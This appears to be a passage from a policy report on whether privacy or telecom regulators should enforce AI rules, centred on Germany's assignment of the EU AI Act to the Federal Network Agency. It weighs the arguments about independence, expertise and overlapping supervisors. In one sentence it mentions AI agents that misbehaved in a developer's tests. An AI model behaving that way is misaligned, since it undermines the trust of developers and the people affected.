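Privacy and telecom regulators have no legal basis to act on many of the dangers in AI models, but governments keep giving them AI duties, and privacy regulators have asked for more. The argument is especially well documented in Germany, where both sides published their reasons. In 2024 the German data protection authorities offered to enforce the EU's AI Act there. The government chose the telecom regulator, the Federal Network Agency, whose new powers took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

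### How privacy regulators asked for the role

Data protection regulators were seeking this job before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, let each government choose its own authority. Two months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) recommended that governments choose data protection authorities. MLex's *Fragmented AI oversight looms in EU as governments plan their own regulators* (2022) quotes Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, calling these authorities "the obvious parties to oversee the privacy aspects of AI".

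The word "accidental" is only partly right, at least in Europe. The GDPR's fit with chatbots was an accident, since legislators wrote it without them in mind, but privacy regulators had been asking for the AI role for almost two years when the Garante stopped ChatGPT. Brazil's ANPD put itself forward on the day it ordered Meta to stop training. A regulator that wants a role has a reason to show that it can do the work, although there is no direct evidence that this influenced any particular case.

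The EDPB argued in *Statement 3/2024 on data protection authorities’ role in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that data protection authorities were fully independent and had already issued guidance and taken enforcement action on AI. It said they also knew about data security and could judge risks to fundamental rights, both of which the AI Act expects of its authorities, and that companies would have a single contact for privacy law and AI law. The EDPB wanted governments to appoint them to oversee high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, and to consider them for most other high-risk uses.

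Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, which take joint positions as the DSK, had made a similar offer two months earlier in *Nationale Zuständigkeiten für die Verordnung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2024). They pointed out that they would keep supervising AI that processes personal data whatever the government decided, so many companies would have two supervisors if another body enforced the AI Act.

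After the digital ministry chose the telecom regulator, the state data protection authorities scaled back their offer. In *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025), they said that they did not need the whole role, only the areas where AI most affects fundamental rights.

### Testing the case for them

Existing authorities can act sooner than new ones, as the Garante did when it stopped ChatGPT in ten days. But this depends on their using powers they already have. After the AI Act came into force in August 2024, Germany took almost two years to assign enforcement to an existing regulator, missing the EU's deadline by nearly a year.

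Independence is a strong argument for giving the job to EU data protection authorities, which nobody in government may instruct, but a weaker one for telecom regulators. Part of Germany's Federal Network Agency works under the supervision of the digital ministry, yet the AI Act requires complete independence for the supervision of AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. The government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), would therefore create a separate independent chamber inside the agency.

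The AI Act requires a government to appoint either a data protection authority or another authority under the same conditions of independence, and whether the German solution is lawful depends on how that second option is read. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the DSK argued that it covers only bodies that already supervised the police's use of data. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* also thought the German solution might breach EU law. But the government's reading seems at least as natural, and the EDPB itself had described other equally independent authorities as an option.

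The government's bill has a provision on tax that is harder to defend. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules, it can use its powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree in time, the case passes to the ministry, which would then judge its own tax administration. The government wanted to protect tax secrecy and the work of the tax offices. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended an amended version of the bill, so the final law may differ on this point. During the consultation, Pia Sombetzki asked for independent and competent oversight of the state's own high-risk AI (Sombetzki 2025, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*).

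Supporters are right that some of these regulators know the AI developers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has dealt with them on about 180 AI products. Telecom regulators know the network operators they license, but they seldom license AI developers.

A regulator's power to withhold something a company needs probably matters more than how well the regulator knows the company. Schwab and colleagues found that financial supervisors' guidance on AI often works like law even though no parliament passed it. An expert who reviewed their findings on the United Arab Emirates said a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. A privacy regulator has no licence to take away. DeepSeek could tell the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, that EU law did not apply to it, which a licensed bank could hardly say to its supervisor.

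The least persuasive argument for having privacy regulators enforce AI rules is that people already bring them AI complaints. People complain about harm they can see, such as a leak or a false accusation, but no customer could have complained about AI agents that misbehaved in a developer's tests. A government can also have one agency receive complaints and another enforce the rules. In Germany, the telecom regulator now receives all complaints under the AI Act and forwards those that other authorities should handle.

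### One interest above the others

Mikołaj Barczentewicz, the critic of the EDPB's opinion on AI models, thinks privacy regulators suffer from "privacy myopia". They can impose fines large enough to affect a whole economy, but they have no firmly enforced duty to consider the economic consequences. In a privacy case, he argues, the company has to defend every interest other than privacy. It will defend people's access to information when that suits its business, so people's other interests may go undefended. He does not think the loose involvement of other authorities solves this.

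The German government made a milder version of the argument. It said that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience regulating products, whereas the AI Act is also meant to create uniform market rules. BfDI (2026), the federal data protection commissioner's submission to parliament, called this a problematic generalisation. The state data protection authorities replied that they have always had to weigh privacy against other rights, such as the freedom to do research or run a business.

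The regulators' record supports both sides. None of the Garante's four findings against ChatGPT concerned what Italians would lose without it. But the Garante let the service return after four weeks, Ireland allowed Meta to resume training, and Belgium accepted that a chatbot company could train on ordinary conversations without consent. Barczentewicz counts Hamburg and France as exceptions to the general attitude among regulators, and adding Ireland and Belgium makes that attitude look less general.

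He suggests letting officials who answer to voters make the decisions, giving strong powers only to authorities with a broad mandate, or making privacy authorities sue in ordinary courts instead of imposing penalties themselves. The court route need not be slow, since Ireland's High Court case over X's AI training ended within weeks. Putting elected politicians in charge, however, would remove the protection against political interference that critics say some telecom regulators lack.

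### Safety as a reason to censor

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a minister's suspected corruption, and the government calls the answers dangerous misinformation. A regulator that reports to that minister and can block websites could take the chatbot offline in the name of safety.

Indonesia's communications ministry has most of the powers needed to police AI, because the same minister makes the rules and is in charge of enforcing them. In 2022 it blocked services such as PayPal for failing to register, not for harmful content. Malaysia's regulator acts less directly, through requests to network operators, but the law defines offensive content broadly.

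No telecom regulator in the AI cases so far has clearly used safety as a pretext. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok over sexual images of real people and restored it within 22 days. These blocks are only weak reassurance, because almost every government wants to stop such images. A dispute over a chatbot's political answers would better test whether these regulators would use safety as a pretext.

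The closest case to the feared abuse involved a different kind of authority, the US Commerce Department. It gave no public reasons for its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. Published reasons or court review would have helped them judge. Britain's Ofcom needs a court's approval to have a service blocked, which would make it harder for a government there to use the regulator against a chatbot it disliked.

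### Skills that privacy work does not teach

Kari Laumann, who ran the Norwegian data protection authority's AI sandbox, warned in 2022 that data protection authorities tend to lack the skills to check systems that use no personal data, MLex reported. This is a serious objection, because regulators would need those skills to deal with the dangers that privacy law misses, such as AI help with malicious software.

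Under the AI Act, a regulator used to judging complaints after the fact would also have to approve some sensitive systems in advance. The supervising authority must assess whether these systems meet the rules, a check that otherwise falls to a specialised testing organisation. Schmidl, in *Herausforderungen für DSB durch KI-VO und Datenregulierung*, described this as one of the tasks facing Austria's data protection authority.

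The EDPB knew that new duties would require more people and money, and lawyers at the firm Matheson gave the same warning about Ireland in the Law Society Gazette's *Give data watchdogs key AI role* (2024). The German government argued against dividing AI supervision among several authorities because specialists are scarce, and each authority would have to build its own expertise while competing for the same few people. This is a good reason to pool experts, but a weaker reason to choose a telecom regulator as the place to do it.

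### Several regulators for one service

Regulators with overlapping responsibilities can make conflicting demands of the same company. Italy's privacy authority told DeepSeek to stop serving Italians, while the competition authority, applying a different law, told it to improve its service to them.

A German police force that uses AI to identify suspects could similarly be supervised by two authorities, the data protection authority for its use of personal data and another for the AI system. The DSK called this an unnecessary duplication. It asked the legislators to state that data protection authorities have the final say on data protection questions and that other regulators must follow their decisions.

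The government raised the same concern in arguing against the DSK. It said that if a privacy authority supervised some AI and the telecom regulator the rest, the two regulators would interpret the AI Act differently and companies would not know whom to ask.

Both sides have a point, because either choice of regulator removes one overlap and leaves another. Putting a data protection authority in charge lets one body apply both privacy law and AI law to the same system. If a telecom regulator is in charge, one body interprets the AI Act for most systems, but many of those systems also have a separate privacy supervisor. Under either choice, the AI Act normally puts financial supervisors in charge of AI that banks use in their regulated business.

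Rules on cooperation would reduce the drawbacks whether or not these regulators get the job. In its 2023 Meta ruling, the EU's Court of Justice required competition authorities that apply data protection rules, as Germany's had done, to cooperate sincerely with data protection regulators. The European Data Protection Board complained in July 2024 that the AI Act set out no clear coordination between privacy regulators and the EU's AI Office, and Mazur found the same gap two years later.

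### A new agency or a coordinator

A new agency can supervise models whether or not they involve personal data or a communications service. The Spanish government planned one as early as 2022, with a budget of €5 million. The United Arab Emirates set up a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026, and Kenya's bill would create a commissioner's office.

Germany's government considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty between the federal states. It rejected the idea mainly because there was not enough time before the EU deadline. It then missed the deadline anyway, so this reason looks weaker in hindsight, although a treaty could have taken much longer.

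The Netherlands planned its algorithm watchdog as a department of the privacy regulator, with a budget of €3.6 million by 2026. The watchdog was to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and bias, so its work would extend beyond privacy. This arrangement keeps AI specialists together without creating a new institution, but they share a head and a budget with the rest of the authority.

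Germany uses a coordinating body, under which sector regulators keep supervising the companies they know and a central office supplies the expertise. The financial supervisor oversees AI in finance, and the state media authorities oversee AI in the media. The Federal Network Agency covers areas that previously had no product regulator, and its Coordination and Competence Centre helps the other regulators with difficult decisions.

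Industry has mostly welcomed Germany's arrangement. The digital association Bitkom called it a pragmatic step in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, but feared a patchwork if the 16 states supervise AI in their own public offices differently. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a research institute, welcomed the use of an existing independent federal authority. The main weakness is that a coordinator may be unable to settle disagreements. Another digital industry association, BVDW, warned in *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that enforcement would diverge unless the law included a binding way to reach a common interpretation.

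### Relying on another jurisdiction's rules

A country can also leave the regulation of general-purpose AI models to another jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss document on general-purpose AI, and an expert reviewer attributed this to the EU AI Act, which also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. This approach takes few resources, and it works if developers make one model for everyone and the EU's rules change that model.

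It is disputed whether one jurisdiction's AI rules change the models used elsewhere, since a developer can vary its documents by country without changing the model. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country. Iradukunda, cited by Schwab and colleagues, therefore expects the code to become the global baseline for companies that signed it.

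A country can make this reliance less passive by recording serious AI incidents within its borders and sharing the records with the AI Office, which can demand information from the developer or test the model. But the AI Office can withdraw a model only from the EU market. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda.

### Should these countries govern models at all?

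Schwab and colleagues set out Anton Leicht's argument that countries without a leading AI developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI. He thinks the EU's attempt to regulate models has faltered because the EU keeps delaying it and enforcement against American developers is politically fragile. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that EU technology rules can no longer spread abroad as they did when few politicians were paying attention.

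If Leicht is right, the case for existing regulators becomes much stronger, because they already deal mostly with services. But a country relying on them would accept the dangers built into a model during training and try to catch them in each product.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their rules concern the use of AI. They also think governments can close important gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which abilities to ban. A parliament could, for example, attach legal consequences to what its country's evaluation body finds. The Dubai International Financial Centre did something similar in 2026, when it added a certification scheme to its 2023 conditions on commercial AI.

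The reply is convincing about institutions inside a country but less so about foreign developers, because a duty to act on test results is of little use if the developer never lets anyone test the model. Government buying power may help. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline, for example, requires evidence from companies that sell generative AI to the government. Leicht treats such conditions as neutral about a model's origin, but objects to conditions that favour domestic suppliers.

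### The cost of changing designs

Germany's bill gives a rough idea of what it costs to add AI duties to existing authorities. The government expected public bodies to spend about €49 million a year, two-thirds of it in the states and municipalities, plus a one-time cost of about €4 million. The Federal Network Agency was to get 43 posts, compared with the 100 reported for an earlier plan. The federal data protection commissioner needed another €1 million a year even though the main role had gone to another authority.

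Changing which regulator has authority can also damage cases already under way. The Rome court annulled the Garante's fine on OpenAI because a new company office had moved responsibility to Ireland before the Garante decided. A new AI law could raise the same question about unfinished cases unless it specifies who keeps them.

A new AI law usually leaves the older regulator's authority in place. South Korea's privacy commission kept its powers when the AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, and it now works alongside the science ministry, which enforces the Act. If a Korean bank's chatbot, built on one of the largest models, gave a customer's account details to a stranger, the privacy commission could investigate the leak and the ministry could examine whether the developer had met its duties for the model. Financial guidelines also ask the bank to tell its supervisor if the failure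 could spread through the financial system.

The Act itself creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the ministry might learn of the failure only if the bank, the developer or another regulator chose to tell it. When Schwab and colleagues finished their mapping, the government was consulting on a rule for operators of the largest models, which could close part of this gap.
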